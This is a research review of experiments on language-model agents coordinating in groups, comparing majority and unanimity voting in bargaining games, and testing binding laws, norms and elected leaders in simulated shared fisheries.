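Larger groups can also do worse even when no one is selfish. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, had agents in groups of 2 to 17 each submit a number, with the shared goal of making the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents could not talk, but in some games they learned after each round how far off the total was. If three agents are 30 short and each adds 30, they overshoot by 60. On average, groups of agents corrected by about 139 per cent of the error, and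 groups of people by about 77 per cent. In large groups, 19 per cent of the people kept the same number for a whole game, which made the total easier for others to adjust, but no agent did this.

Both people and agents needed more rounds in larger groups. So if a large group of agents empties a lake, the cause may be poor coordination rather than greed, and the experimenter needs a way to tell the two apart.

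### An experiment that would answer the question

A suitable test could use the four-player public goods game, with each player given 20 tokens. One player would be either a single agent or a team of three copies of the same model. That player would contribute all 20 tokens or keep them all, and the other three players would follow the same script in every condition. Every team member would earn the team's full payoff, as in Sauermann and Glassmann's experiment.

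| Condition | What the experimenter can learn from it |
|---|---|
| One agent replies once | How often the model contributes by default |
| One agent reconsiders its choice over several messages | The effect of extra reasoning, by comparison with a single reply |
| Three separate solo replies, which the experimenter combines by the voting rule | The effect of the voting rule alone, by comparison with a single reply |
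| A team votes without discussion | The effect of knowing that one is in a team, by comparison with combined solo replies |
| A team discusses and then votes | The effect of discussion, by comparison with a team that only votes |

Each of the three conditions with several replies would need a majority-rule version and a unanimity version. In the unanimity versions, the experimenter would also vary whether a team that fails to agree contributes everything or nothing.

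Combining separate solo replies is the control for repeated sampling. Suppose that a single agent contributes 70 per cent of the time, three combined replies do so 78 per cent of the time under majority rule, teams without discussion 72 per cent and teams with discussion 60 per cent. The overall difference between a single agent and a team with discussion is then

(78 − 70) + (72 − 78) + (60 − 72) = 8 − 6 − 12 = −10 percentage points.

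Comparing only the single agents with the discussing teams would show a 10-point fall in cooperation. The other conditions show that being in a team and talking reduced cooperation by a combined 18 points, and that majority rule offset 8 of them. If the team members were copies that always voted alike, majority rule would have no effect of its own.

A team that discusses its decision also produces more reasoning than an agent that replies once, and Li and Shirado's results suggest that the extra reasoning could reduce cooperation by itself. The agent that reconsiders alone should therefore write and reread about as much text as the team does in its discussion. If its contributions fall as far as the team's, deciding together probably explains little of the team's decline.

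An experiment comparing a team with a single agent could miss a real effect unless the single agent cooperates some of the time but not always. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that eight of nine models defected essentially every time in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, which leaves almost no room for a team to cooperate less. When Liu and colleagues told agents in a public goods game to maximise their earnings, contributions fell almost to zero. With a neutral instruction to decide how to use their credits, agents contributed something in about 85 per cent of decisions. Liu and colleagues chose such settings from trial runs and fixed them before testing anything else, which prevents an experimenter from picking the settings that give the desired result. Results obtained with a neutral instruction might not hold for agents told to maximise their own payoff.

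The single agent should also respond to a change in payoffs, unlike most of the models Huynh and colleagues tested, which contributed about the fair share whatever the risk.

An experiment can separate the effect of being in a group from the effect of facing one by describing the same scripted opponents as individuals to half of the players and as teams to the other half. The descriptions should not reveal which model any player runs on, because in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, information about the similarity between two players led some models to cooperate, and the effect varied greatly between models.

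The effect of telling an agent that it belongs to a team may depend on how the experimenter words the sentence. Liu and colleagues added a sentence to their agents' profiles saying that the agent contributed about as much as it expected others to. Placed at the end of the profile, the sentence made contributions 12 percentage points more frequent, but near the beginning only about 4 points. Half of their 26 wordings of another rule, a dislike of earning less than others, changed contributions in the opposite direction from their prediction. Researchers who test only one description of the team could easily mistake an effect of its wording or position for a general effect of belonging to a team.

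An experimenter needs about 350 independent games in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in cooperation from 70 to 60 per cent at the usual significance level. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* used ten replies per condition for each decision, which can leave a standard error of 16 percentage points. One advantage of language models over people is that every game can start with an agent that has no memory of earlier ones, so practice cannot explain a difference between playing alone and playing in a team.

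In a fishery experiment, the experimenter should also run every condition with a lake that the player does not share, as Gillet and colleagues did with people, to distinguish greed from poor planning or coordination.

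## What changes when language-model agents must agree by majority or by unanimity?

When language-model agents with conflicting interests vote, they reach more agreements under majority rule, but those agreements often harm the agents who are outvoted. Requiring unanimity prevents this harm, but the agents then often fail to agree. The evidence comes mainly from two bargaining studies in which agents divided benefits. Neither study involved a resource that the agents could overuse, so both give only indirect evidence about whether agents would restrain their use of one.

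In Ali's bargaining games, three representatives each look after their own constituency, and two constituencies can gain by making the third worse off. The games therefore test the case for a veto more directly than the Cologne experiment, where teammates always earned the same amount.

### The same games under both rules

GPT-4.1 played 18 games under each rule, each with a menu of eight plans. The three constituencies' interests coincided in six games and conflicted in the other 12. In each of those 12, exactly one plan would leave all three better off than the fallback they would receive if the vote failed.

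One representative, the agenda setter, opened with an offer, and the other two replied with simultaneous counteroffers. The agenda setter then made a single final offer, and all three voted on it. Ali ran this last stage twice for each game and rule, once showing the agents only which plans the others had named and once also showing the others' messages. The 12 conflict games therefore produced 24 final votes under each rule.

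| Final offers in the conflict games | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, at one constituency's expense | 15 | 0 |
| Passed, to everyone's benefit | 0 | 2 |
| No change from the fallback | 9 | 22 |

When interests coincided, the agents adopted the best plan for everyone in every vote, whichever rule applied.

Across all 18 games, the worst-off constituency received an average of 5.1 points more under unanimity than under majority rule, on a scale from 0 to 100. The rule made no difference in the six games without conflict, so the average gain in the other 12 was about 7.7 points. The gain came mostly from constituencies receiving their fallback payoffs under unanimity, since only two of 24 votes produced anything better.

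Under unanimity, none of the 24 counteroffers in the conflict games was for the plan that would have helped everyone. The agenda setter put that plan to a final vote only twice, and it passed both times, so the voters were not to blame for the missing agreements. Seeing the others' messages did not clearly make agenda setters more willing to concede.

People seem to adapt their offers to the voting rule more readily than language-model agents do. Miller and Vanberg's proposers did so when they needed every vote, but they could divide the money in any proportions, while Ali's agents had to find the one suitable plan among eight.

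### How a veto can prevent a loss and still miss a better deal

The game described earlier, in which the second representative vetoed the proposer's offer, comes from a later experiment that Ali ran under unanimity with Qwen3-Next-80B. The proposer could choose from four plans, including a second compromise that would also have helped everyone.

| Plan | Proposer | Second constituency | Third constituency | Total |
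|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan the second representative requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 |
| The plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 |
| Another compromise, which nobody put to a vote | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 |
| The fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 |

When the second representative voted, it could choose only between 33 points for its constituency if it accepted the proposal and 42 if it vetoed it. It chose the veto, which left it 16 points short of the plan it had requested. The proposer ended with 41 points. It could have offered the other compromise, which would have given it 57 points and given both voters a reason to accept.

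The proposer gambled by offering the plan worth 77 instead of the other compromise, worth 57, since it would get only 41 if its offer failed. If it was certain the compromise would pass, the gamble made sense only if its offer had more than a 44 per cent chance of passing, because (57 − 41) / (77 − 41) ≈ 0.44. But the offer needed the vote of a representative who was instructed to maximise its payoff and whose constituency would lose 9 points. The proposer behaved as though it needed only one other vote, as under majority rule, when it needed two.

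The rejected plan also had the highest total. If the first and third constituencies could have transferred 25 points to the second, it would have had the 58 it asked for, and the other two would have had 123 between them, compared with 111 under the plan the second requested. Ali's agents could not make such transfers. Contracts for payments worked well in CoopEval, so allowing compensation might reduce the points lost to a veto, though nobody has tested this in Ali's games.

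### Control of the ballot

The example comes from a set of 60 games with four plans each. In every game, the plan that was best for the proposer harmed one of the other constituencies, while two compromises would have helped all three constituencies. The harmed constituency's representative could publicly request a plan before the proposer chose its offer. In all 60 games, it requested the compromise that was better for its own constituency.

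Ali tested whether showing the proposer how many constituencies would gain from each plan would change its offers. In each game, two copies of the proposer saw the same payoffs, request and reminder that an offer needed three yes votes, but only one copy saw the counts. In the example above, the counts were three for each compromise, two for the plan the proposer offered and zero for the fallback. Each copy made an offer, and new voters, who did not see the counts, voted on it.

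| What the proposer offered in 60 games | Without counts | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| The requested compromise | 4 | 17 |
| The compromise that paid the proposer more | 2 | 14 |
| A plan that harmed the requesting constituency | 54 | 29 |

All 37 compromise offers passed, and the requesting representative vetoed the other 83 offers. Showing the counts therefore raised the number of agreements that helped everyone from 6 to 31. The rate of such agreements rose by 42 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 19 to 59).

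With the counts, the model improved greatly, but only to about the level of chance. Two of the four plans helped everyone, so a proposer that picked at random would have offered one of them in 30 of the 60 games on average. Without the counts, the model did much worse than that, which suggests that it favored the plan with the highest payoff for itself and neglected whether that plan could pass. Putting the requested plan to a vote would have offered everyone a gain in all 60 games. Ali did not test either procedure with voters.

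The counts also did not make the model a good strategist for its own constituency. In every game, a selfish proposer that could predict the votes would have chosen the compromise that gave it more. The model chose that compromise only 14 times, slightly less often than the requested plan. Both compromises had a count of three, and Ali points out that the model may have picked any plan marked "three" without working out how anyone would vote. It may also have considered the requested plan safer because another representative had already endorsed it.

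In an earlier set of 60 games, agreements that helped everyone rose from 1 to 37, but the counts in those games came with an extra reminder of the three-vote requirement. That reminder could have caused some of the increase, so Ali gave it to both copies of the proposer in the final experiment.

Similar help also changed GPT-4.1's offers. Ali asked the model for new final offers in the 12 conflict games under unanimity, following the same discussions. It proposed the compromise once with the original instructions, and nine times with instructions that included a count of those who would gain and told it to assume that representatives would vote for a gain and against a loss. Nobody voted on the new offers, but the result suggests that Qwen was not the only model with this difficulty.

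Theories of bargaining usually assume that a selfish proposer has more foresight. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) explains that under majority rule such a proposer seeks just enough votes to win, often from a partner who would do badly if negotiations continued. But a proposer that is unsure of its own or the others' reasoning may hedge by offering its partner more, or even a deal that benefits everyone. Without help, Ali's proposers rarely hedged this way, even though a single rejection ended the game.

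### How far Ali's results reach

Ali's paper is a small preprint. Within each study, one model played all three roles, so the results do not cover committees that mix different models. All payoffs were known, the menus were short and the proposer made only one binding offer. In longer negotiations, a rejected proposer could learn from the vote and try again.

The agents were also instructed to be selfish. An agent told to serve all three constituencies might have proposed a compromise from the start. The experiments therefore show how agents with opposed goals use each rule, but not how generous the models would be without those goals.

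Voting in the Qwen games was perfect partly because of how Ali chose the model. To qualify, a model had to make at least 23 of 24 test decisions correctly and reject every losing offer on which its vote was decisive. A smaller model made 22 correct decisions and did not qualify. Ballots also showed each voter what its constituency would receive from the offer and from the fallback.

Agents vote less predictably when they must work out the incentives themselves. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), ten different models proposed laws on artificial intelligence and voted on the proposals. An agent earned 10 points if its proposal won, and every agent earned 5 if the vote was undecided. If all ten voted for themselves, each would earn 5, whereas the average in a round with a winner was 1. Agents that cared only about points would therefore have done well to deadlock every round, but only 30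 of 120 rounds were undecided. The study used small models and did not compare majority with unanimity, so it mainly shows that a points incentive alone does not guarantee self-interested voting.

The Qwen games had no majority condition, so only Ali's experiment with GPT-4.1 compares the two rules directly. All 83 harmful offers in the Qwen games would have passed under majority rule if the representatives who stood to gain had voted for them, but proposers might have made different offers under that rule.

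### Dividing goods over several rounds

Cho, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *RoundTable*, gave agents more time to agree. Three agents running on GPT-4o-mini had ten rounds to divide 100 units each of three goods. Every agent had instructions to maximise its own utility, and each valued a different good most:

utility = (units of its favourite good)^0.8 × (units of the second good)^0.1 × (units of the third good)^0.1.

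In each round, the agents exchanged messages, proposed ways to divide the goods and voted. They began with nothing, and any division they adopted stayed in force until another replaced it. The researchers ran 100 groups under each of six voting rules, including plurality rule, in which the proposal with the most votes wins even without a majority.

| Result after ten rounds | Unanimity | Majority | Plurality |
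|---|---|---|---|
| Total utility, as a share of the maximum | 48% | 80% | 77% |
| Lowest agent's utility, as a share of the highest agent's | 88% | 64% | 58% |
| Share of rounds in which total utility stayed the same | 93% | 71% | 69% |

Unanimity led to more equal results but much lower totals. Its total was 87 per cent lower than the best-performing rule's after the first round and still 39 per cent lower after the last. Rules that let agents rate or rank all the proposals produced high totals sooner than majority rule, but the final totals were about the same.

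Even an equal split, with each agent receiving a third of every good, would have been better than the average result under unanimity. It would have given each agent a utility of 33.3, for a total of 100, which is 63 per cent of the maximum. The best division gives each agent 80 units of its favourite good and 10 of each of the others, for a utility of about 52.8 each and 158 in total.

The low average probably reflects groups that never agreed. Total utility stayed the same in 93 per cent of rounds, so over ten rounds it changed an average of 0.7 times per group. At least 30 of the 100 groups therefore saw no change and finished at zero, where they had started. The remaining groups must have averaged at least 69 per cent of the maximum (48.5 / 0.70), not far below the result for majority rule.

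Each agent in this experiment could support only one proposal, so unanimity required all three to choose the same one. If each agent picked one of three proposals at random, all three would agree with probability 1/9, and at least two would agree with probability 7/9. Ali's representatives, by contrast, could vote yes to any acceptable offer, even if it was not their favourite. An experiment that combined bargaining over several rounds with yes-or-no votes might therefore find a smaller difference between majority and unanimity.

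Total utility in RoundTable is also a poor measure of whether agents hold back to preserve something for later. An agent that takes more leaves less for the others, but the stock neither regrows nor collapses, so a high total means only that goods went to the agents that valued them most.

### When the agents want the same answer

The voting rule seems to matter much less when agents share a goal. In another task by Cho and colleagues, three agents with different information tried to predict how a person would rate a film. After ten rounds, their average error was 0.88 rating points under unanimity and 0.86 under majority rule.

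In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared ways for groups of three copies of Llama 3 to decide on an answer. They used three sets of questions that mainly test knowledge and three that mainly test reasoning. With the smaller version of the model, voting scored 13.2 points higher on average than consensus on the reasoning questions, while consensus scored 2.8 points higher on the knowledge questions.

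In this study, a "consensus" could require the agreement of more than half, more than two-thirds or all of the agents, so the headline numbers above don't show how majority differs from unanimity. The researchers also report results for each version separately, which allows a more relevant comparison.

| Question set | Majority, smaller model | Unanimity, smaller model | Majority, larger model | Unanimity, larger model |
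|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 53.2 | 54.2 | 74.0 | 72.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 36.4 | 36.3 | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 32.3 | 30.0 | 43.7 | 45.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reasoning) | 43.1 | 43.4 | 58.2 | 56.7 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 59.9 | 58.8 | 80.1 | 78.1 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 27.8 | 28.2 | 61.3 | 61.3 |

The two thresholds never differ by more than 2.3 points, and neither is consistently better. Much of the large advantage of voting over consensus comes from MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, where the smaller model scored 54.8 with voting and 28.4 with consensus. The larger model scored 59.6 with voting and 60.9 with consensus. Kaesberg and colleagues attribute the smaller model's low consensus score to its failure to follow instructions on these questions. With the larger model, the average advantage of voting on reasoning questions falls to about 4.4 points, and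 the average advantage of consensus on knowledge questions falls to 0.7.

The procedures differed in the length of discussion as well as the voting rule. Groups that voted had to discuss the question for three rounds first, while groups seeking a consensus could stop as soon as enough agents agreed, usually after one or two rounds.

The higher the level of agreement required, the better the agents scored on questions that had no answer in the accompanying text. Requiring everyone to agree may make a group less likely to accept one agent's invented answer, much as a veto can prevent a harmful change.

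*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) explains that researchers in this field usually score a group by comparing its answer with a known correct one. No agent gains from making the group answer incorrectly, so these results do not measure willingness to give something up for others. Tillmann also finds that papers on such debates do not always distinguish consensus from majority voting in the same way, so their labels do not reliably show whether an agent had a veto.

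### Disagreement without selfishness

A group may fail to reach unanimity even when no member has a reason to hold out. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave agents different starting numbers and asked them to settle on one of these within 50 rounds. The agents had no reason to prefer one number over another. Only 41.6 per cent of the 600 runs without saboteurs succeeded. The success rate fell from 46.6 per cent with four agents to 33.3 per cent with sixteen. Most failures occurred because the agents ran out of time.

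Success also depended on the model and the instructions. The larger of two small Qwen3 models succeeded in 67 per cent of runs and the smaller in 16 per cent. The larger model succeeded in 59 per cent of runs when it was told that saboteurs might be present, and in 75 per cent when it was not. An experimenter who sees a team fail to agree on a catch limit should therefore check whether the same agents can agree on a number they have no stake in.

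*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) added a mild conflict of interest. In most of the games, 36 agents in a network had to agree on red or blue within 50 rounds, and each could see only its neighbours' choices. An agent earned £0.20 if everyone chose its preferred colour, £0.15 if everyone chose the other and nothing if they failed to agree. If giving way would secure an agreement, holding out made sense only if an agent had more than a 75 per cent chance of winning everyone else over.

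Six freely downloadable models reached agreement in 165 of 2,160 games, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 129 of 180. The difference is larger in the six conditions that all the models played, where the downloadable models agreed in 2 of 1,080 games. Poor agreement is therefore not a general property of language models. But GPT-5.6 Sol never reached agreement when the agents could not communicate and the network consisted of small, tightly connected clusters.

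Jones and colleagues measured stubbornness by how often an agent chose a different colour from most of its neighbours. Games with more of this behaviour were less likely to end in agreement, and GPT-5.6 Sol was much less stubborn than the other models. All agents faced equivalent incentives, so stubbornness can vary without any difference in selfish goals. The experiment does not show whether agents that want to contribute little are also more stubborn, as Sauermann and Glassmann propose for people.

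The power to block agreement also did not help a minority get its way. In one version, the five best-connected agents preferred red and the other 31 preferred blue. The downloadable models agreed in 26 of 180 such games, always on blue. In similar experiments with people, well-connected minorities have often prevailed. The researchers did not test majority rule, but in their games with evenly divided preferences, the largest connected group of one colour averaged more than 24 agents for four of the six downloadable models, so a simple majority would often have been enough for a decision.

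### What each rule would protect in a fishery

These results suggest that majority rule prevents one member from blocking every change, while unanimity lets each member block a change that would leave it worse off than the default. Neither rule ensures that the best proposal is put to a vote.

The choice between majority and unanimity could decide whether a shared resource survives. Suppose three agents fish a lake that holds 100 tons and can supply 50 tons a month. If they fail to agree on limits, they empty it in the first month and catch about 33 tons each. With equal limits, each could catch 200 tons over a year. But the agent that controls the ballot proposes limits for the year of 290 tons each for two agents and only 20 for the third.

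If all three vote for their own interests, the proposal passes under majority rule. The lake survives, but the third agent is 13 tons worse off than without an agreement. Under unanimity, the third agent vetoes the proposal, and the lake collapses. Majority rule therefore looks better if a researcher measures only survival, but unanimity looks better if the researcher counts only the agents made worse off by an agreement. Under either rule, all three would have voted for the equal limit if the proposer had offered it.

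## What happens when language-model agents vote on binding rules for a shared resource?

Language-model agents that can vote on binding rules for a shared resource seem to preserve it better while there is enough for everyone, but when there isn't, they tend to vote down the rules that could save most of the group. The main evidence comes from Rehm's fishery, in which agents write their own laws. In this and related experiments, agents vote on rules, sanctions or leaders, but each still chooses its own catch. None of the experiments tests a team that acts as a single player or compares majority rule with unanimity, so the evidence on both questions is only indirect.

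### How the agents make laws

Rehm's simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, adds lawmaking to the GovSim fishery, in which the remaining fish double after each harvest. A round has five steps:

1. Each of the five agents chooses its catch.
2. The agents talk, and each may propose one law as a short program, for instance to limit catches, share out a common treasury or remove an agent.
3. The software tries out each law on a copy of the fishery. If a law breaks the rules of the simulation, for instance by creating resources from nothing, its author sees the error and has two chances to correct it.
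4. The agents vote. They see a one-sentence summary of each law and a list of what it would change immediately, but not the program itself. A law needs a majority to pass.
5. The software carries out the laws that pass and runs them again every round until the agents repeal or amend them.

Each agent needs 7 tons of fish a round. If it catches less, it draws on its savings. If those run out, it starves and leaves the game permanently.

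Rehm ran the game at three levels of scarcity. With plenty, the lake can always hold 100 tons. Under duress, its capacity soon falls to 65 tons, and all five agents can survive only if they save some of the early surplus. Under fatal scarcity, capacity falls to 56 tons, and the lake can supply only 28 tons a round. Five agents need 35, so the shortfall equals one agent's needs. The group must remove a member, let one starve or draw on resources from outside the lake.

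A run again counts as successful if it lasts twelve rounds without starvation. Each of eight models played every condition five times, with the same model in all five roles.

| Scarcity | Sustainable catch per round, at the lowest capacity | Successful runs without laws | Successful runs with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 50 tons | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 32.5 tons | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal | 28 tons | 0.0% | 2.5% |

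The gain from laws when the resource is plentiful is promising but uncertain. Rehm paired each run that had laws with one that didn't, using the same model and the same random seed, which fixes the simulation's chance events. In 12 pairs only the run with laws succeeded, and in 3 pairs only the run without them did (p = 0.035). But this was one of six comparisons between populations with and without laws, and correcting for all six raises the p-value to 0.211.

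Much of the gain also came from one model. Without laws, populations of Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round and lasted 2.6 rounds on average. With laws, they succeeded in four runs out of five. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws, falling from three successes to one, while GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded every time either way. Mistral Large 3 never succeeded, although without laws its agents never took more in total than the lake could replace. On average, more than three of the five agents starved, even though the lake could have fed them all. They were catching too little, so a limit on catches would not have helped them.

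### Why the agents rejected laws that could have saved them

In the populations that failed under scarcity, agents had usually thought of removing members. Across the three levels, agents made 2,171 valid proposals and passed about a quarter of them, but they passed almost none of the laws that would have immediately removed a member.

| Kind of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
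| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the agents' names on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal that would happen only later, with no names on the ballot | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Agents that wrote removal laws rarely chose a victim. In 98 per cent of cases, the program contained only a general condition, such as catching too little to survive, and the trial run then showed which agents met it. In ordinary runs and runs with a reserve under fatal scarcity, agents voted for their own removal laws 66 per cent of the time when the ballot listed only other agents for removal, but 19 per cent when it listed the agent that wrote the law. Many had apparently not realised that their own law would apply to them.

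Self-preservation explains only part of why the laws failed to pass. Under fatal scarcity, agents listed for removal voted for the law about 6 per cent of the time, but agents who would have stayed voted for it only 18 per cent of the time. If every agent had voted only for its own survival, a law that removed one agent could have passed by four votes to one.

The laws also tended to call for more removals than the basic arithmetic required. Removing one agent would bring the population's needs down to the 28 tons that a well-kept lake could supply, but 91 of the 118 laws on the ballot that named agents would have removed two or more at once. Some of the agents that proposed these laws may have had good reason, since an overfished lake supplies less than 28 tons.

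Only one of those 91 laws passed. It came from a population of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents and listed four of them for removal, including the law's author. The vote was three to two, and all three votes in favour came from agents on the list. The only agent that would have stayed voted against it. This was also the only successful run of the 40 under fatal scarcity, so the 2.5 per cent success rate comes entirely from this population.

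Passing a removal law late may not help much. Among the runs under fatal scarcity in which agents removed someone, all seven with a first removal in the opening three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six in which the first removal came in the second half of the game. Rehm treats this as suggestive, because a population that passes a law early may already be in better condition.

### What voters see on the ballot

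Removal laws passed more often when the ballot listed no victims, but the laws without listed victims could also have differed in other ways. To test the effect of listing victims, Rehm had agents vote on edited copies of one law from an actual run. Once the stock fell below a threshold, the law limited everyone's catch and removed any agent that could not meet its needs. With a high threshold, the law removed an agent at once, and the ballot named that agent. With a low threshold, the law would remove the agent only in a later crisis, and the ballot listed no immediate effects. In a control version, the law raised the same agent's catch limit instead of removing it.

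| When the law takes effect | Votes for removing the agent | Votes for helping the same agent |
|---|---|---|
| At once, with the agent's name on the ballot | 8.3% | 60.1% |
| Later, with no name on the ballot | 54.7% | 63.0% |
| Later, with a warning that gives the agent's name | 32.6% | – |

A law that removed the agent got about 52 points less support than one that helped it when the removal was immediate, but only about 8 points less when the removal was deferred. The voters, the lake and the rest of the law were the same. Seven of the eight models approved the removal more often when it was deferred, while the eighth, GPT-5.4 Nano, rejected nearly every version.

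These percentages are shares of individual votes, not of laws that would pass. If five agents voted independently at these rates, a majority would approve the immediate removal about 0.5 per cent of the time and the deferred one about 59 per cent of the time. Majority rule would thus make the difference in outcomes larger than the difference in individual votes. If the agents all ran on the same model, their votes would probably be more alike than independent votes.

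A follow-up experiment tested the effects of delay and anonymity separately. Immediate removal of an agent won 9.3 per cent of votes when the ballot named the agent and 15.0 per cent when it said only "1 agent". Deferred removal won 33.0 per cent with a name and 55.0 per cent without one, so delay mattered more than anonymity. Naming the agent mattered mainly when that agent was the voter. It reduced support for deferred removal from 54 to 15 per cent when the name was the voter's own, but only from 56 to 51 per cent when it was another agent's.

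Two-thirds of the voters who saw the usual summary mentioned the deferred removal when they explained their vote, so the agents had not simply failed to notice it. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full program, 80 per cent mentioned it. Support for the deferred version fell from 74 to 35 per cent, and support for the immediate version fell from 12 to 4 per cent. The full program made voters more cautious, but the deferred version still had more support.

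Voters also had a sensible reason to prefer a deferred removal, since it might never happen. In the live games, agents enacted 66 such laws, and only 24 of the runs with those laws went on to remove anyone, compared with 28 of 31 for laws that listed a victim on the ballot. Voters may have been responding to a real difference in risk as well as to presentation.

Other wording also had large effects. In a separate experiment with 5,760 ballots, Rehm added short notes to a law that removed one agent. With no note, agents under fatal scarcity accepted their own removal 34 per cent of the time. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and a note about putting one's own survival first lowered it to 2.5 per cent. The duty note also praised removal and promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, so the result shows how far instructions can move the vote rather than how much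 agents care about the group.

Agents seemed more concerned about procedure than about harm to others. Across all levels of scarcity, a note that removal required a documented offence and a prior warning cut support for removing another agent by 28 points, while a note that the removed agent would not survive cut it by only 10. Agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90 per cent of ballots regardless of the note, so these reports did not predict how they would vote.

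### One lawmaker, a reserve or more reasoning

If voting blocks useful laws, letting one agent decide might help. Under fatal scarcity, Rehm tested this and two changes that kept majority voting: a treasury containing 100 units, and extended reasoning, in which the models worked through the problem before proposing and voting.

| Condition under fatal scarcity | Successful runs | Removal laws proposed | Removal laws enacted |
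|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 147 | 5 |
| One agent enacts laws without a vote | 15.0% | 32 | 32 |
| Majority vote with a reserve | 27.5% | 49 | 5 |
| Majority vote with extended reasoning | 27.5% | 156 | 47 |

The improvement with a single lawmaker was not statistically significant (p = 0.062). Four of the six successes with a single lawmaker came from Qwen 3.5 122B and the other two from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every removal law took effect, but populations with one lawmaker enacted slightly fewer laws in total than those that voted, so the change combined concentrated power with less legislation. The comparison also does not show how a single agent would manage the fishery alone, because the other agents still chose their own catches.

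Concentrated power can do much more damage when it gives an agent an advantage in the harvest. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) let a dominant agent choose its harvest from a shared resource after seeing what the others had taken. The survival rate fell by 87.3 per cent relative to groups with equal power. An agent that moves last can take whatever the others have left for regrowth. Rehm's lawmaker could instead impose limits on everyone, though it was also privileged, because the software would not let a law remove it.

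The reserve helped by making it less necessary to remove members. At the lake's lowest capacity, five agents are 7 tons short each round, or at most 84 over twelve rounds, so the reserve's 100 units could cover the gap if the agents also kept their harvest sustainable. They still had to pass laws to distribute the reserve. Ten of the eleven successful runs kept all five members. The share of proposals that passed hardly changed (24.4 per cent with the reserve, 23.6 per cent without), which suggests that the agents did better because they had more to distribute, not because they agreed more readily.

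With extended reasoning, the share of proposals that passed rose from 24 to 62 per cent, and all eleven successes involved removing members. The voting rule and the lake were the same as in the ordinary runs, so a researcher who tested majority rule in only one setting could have judged it either almost useless or moderately effective. The result also differs from the public goods games in which reasoning models contributed less. When a population faces collapse, even a selfish agent has reason to support a rule that preserves the resource, as long as it expects to remain a member.

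The two changes also suited different models. With a reserve, Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded in all five runs and Qwen 3.5 122B in none, although the 122B model was the most successful under a single lawmaker. With five runs per model, these differences are only descriptive, but they make it unlikely that one institution is best for every population.

### Votes that do not bind anyone

A vote can also change behaviour when no software enforces the result. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated a fishery in which agents had no formula for their payoffs and had to infer the consequences of their choices from experience. Each round, every agent proposed a norm in ordinary language, such as a limit on fishing, and then voted on the proposals. The software announced the winning norm to all agents but did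 not force them to follow it. Agents could punish others at a loss to themselves, and they judged for themselves who deserved it. They could also see how well some of the others were doing and imitate the successful ones.

Gupta and colleagues removed the voting, the imitation or both to find out which part mattered. They tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B in rich and poor environments, with instructions that initially made the agents selfish, altruistic or a mix of the two. A run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the stock collapsed or an agent starved.

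| Version | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Voting on a norm, without imitation | 27.1 |
| Voting and imitation | about 23.0 |
| Imitation, without voting | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

The figure of 23.0 follows from the researchers' average of 21.0 across all four versions, if each version had the same number of runs. Voting on a norm added about 11 rounds without imitation and about 5 with it. Imitation may have weakened the effect because an agent that overfishes looks successful until the stock runs low. The benefit also depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o populations lasted 16.7 rounds on average, compared with 32.3 for the other two models.

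This comparison measures the effect of the whole procedure of proposing, voting on and announcing a norm, so the vote itself may not be what helped. Perhaps any reasonable norm would have worked if every agent heard it, even one the software picked at random from the proposals. This is a serious possibility because stating the sustainable limit was enough to save the fishery for some of the models that Curvo and colleagues tested.

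The experiment also leaves open the role of punishment among language models. Gupta and colleagues found that cooperation faded faster without punishment, but they tested this with simple rule-following programs. In the language-model populations, they removed voting and imitation but kept the other settings the same.

### Electing a leader

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had agents vote for a leader instead of a norm. In each cycle of their fishery, four candidates published plans for managing the lake. The other agents voted, and the candidate with the most votes won, even without a majority. Every agent, including the candidates, then chose its catch privately. The leader reported on the harvest and opened a discussion, but had no power to enforce its plan.

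The researchers gave each candidate one of four attitudes. Altruistic candidates put the group's reward first, even at their own expense, while prosocial ones valued both the group's reward and their own. Individualistic candidates looked after themselves, and competitive ones also wanted the others to do worse. The voters had neutral instructions. Across all the experiments, populations with elected leaders caught 55.4 per cent more in total than those without leaders and survived 128.6 per cent longer. The table gives the results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents told to be truthful.

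| Leadership | Average cycles survived (of 6) | Average total catch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 118 |
| Appointed, competitive | 1.1 | 101 |
| Appointed, individualistic | 3.2 | 165 |
| Appointed, altruistic | 5.2 | 182 |
| Appointed, prosocial | 5.8 | 221 |
| Elected | 4.5 | 179 |

An appointed prosocial leader did better than the average elected one, but elections protected the group from being stuck with a bad leader. Prosocial and altruistic candidates won most of the votes, and competitive ones often won none. Even so, catches were less equal in populations with elections than under an appointed prosocial leader, partly because competitive candidates kept taking large catches after they lost.

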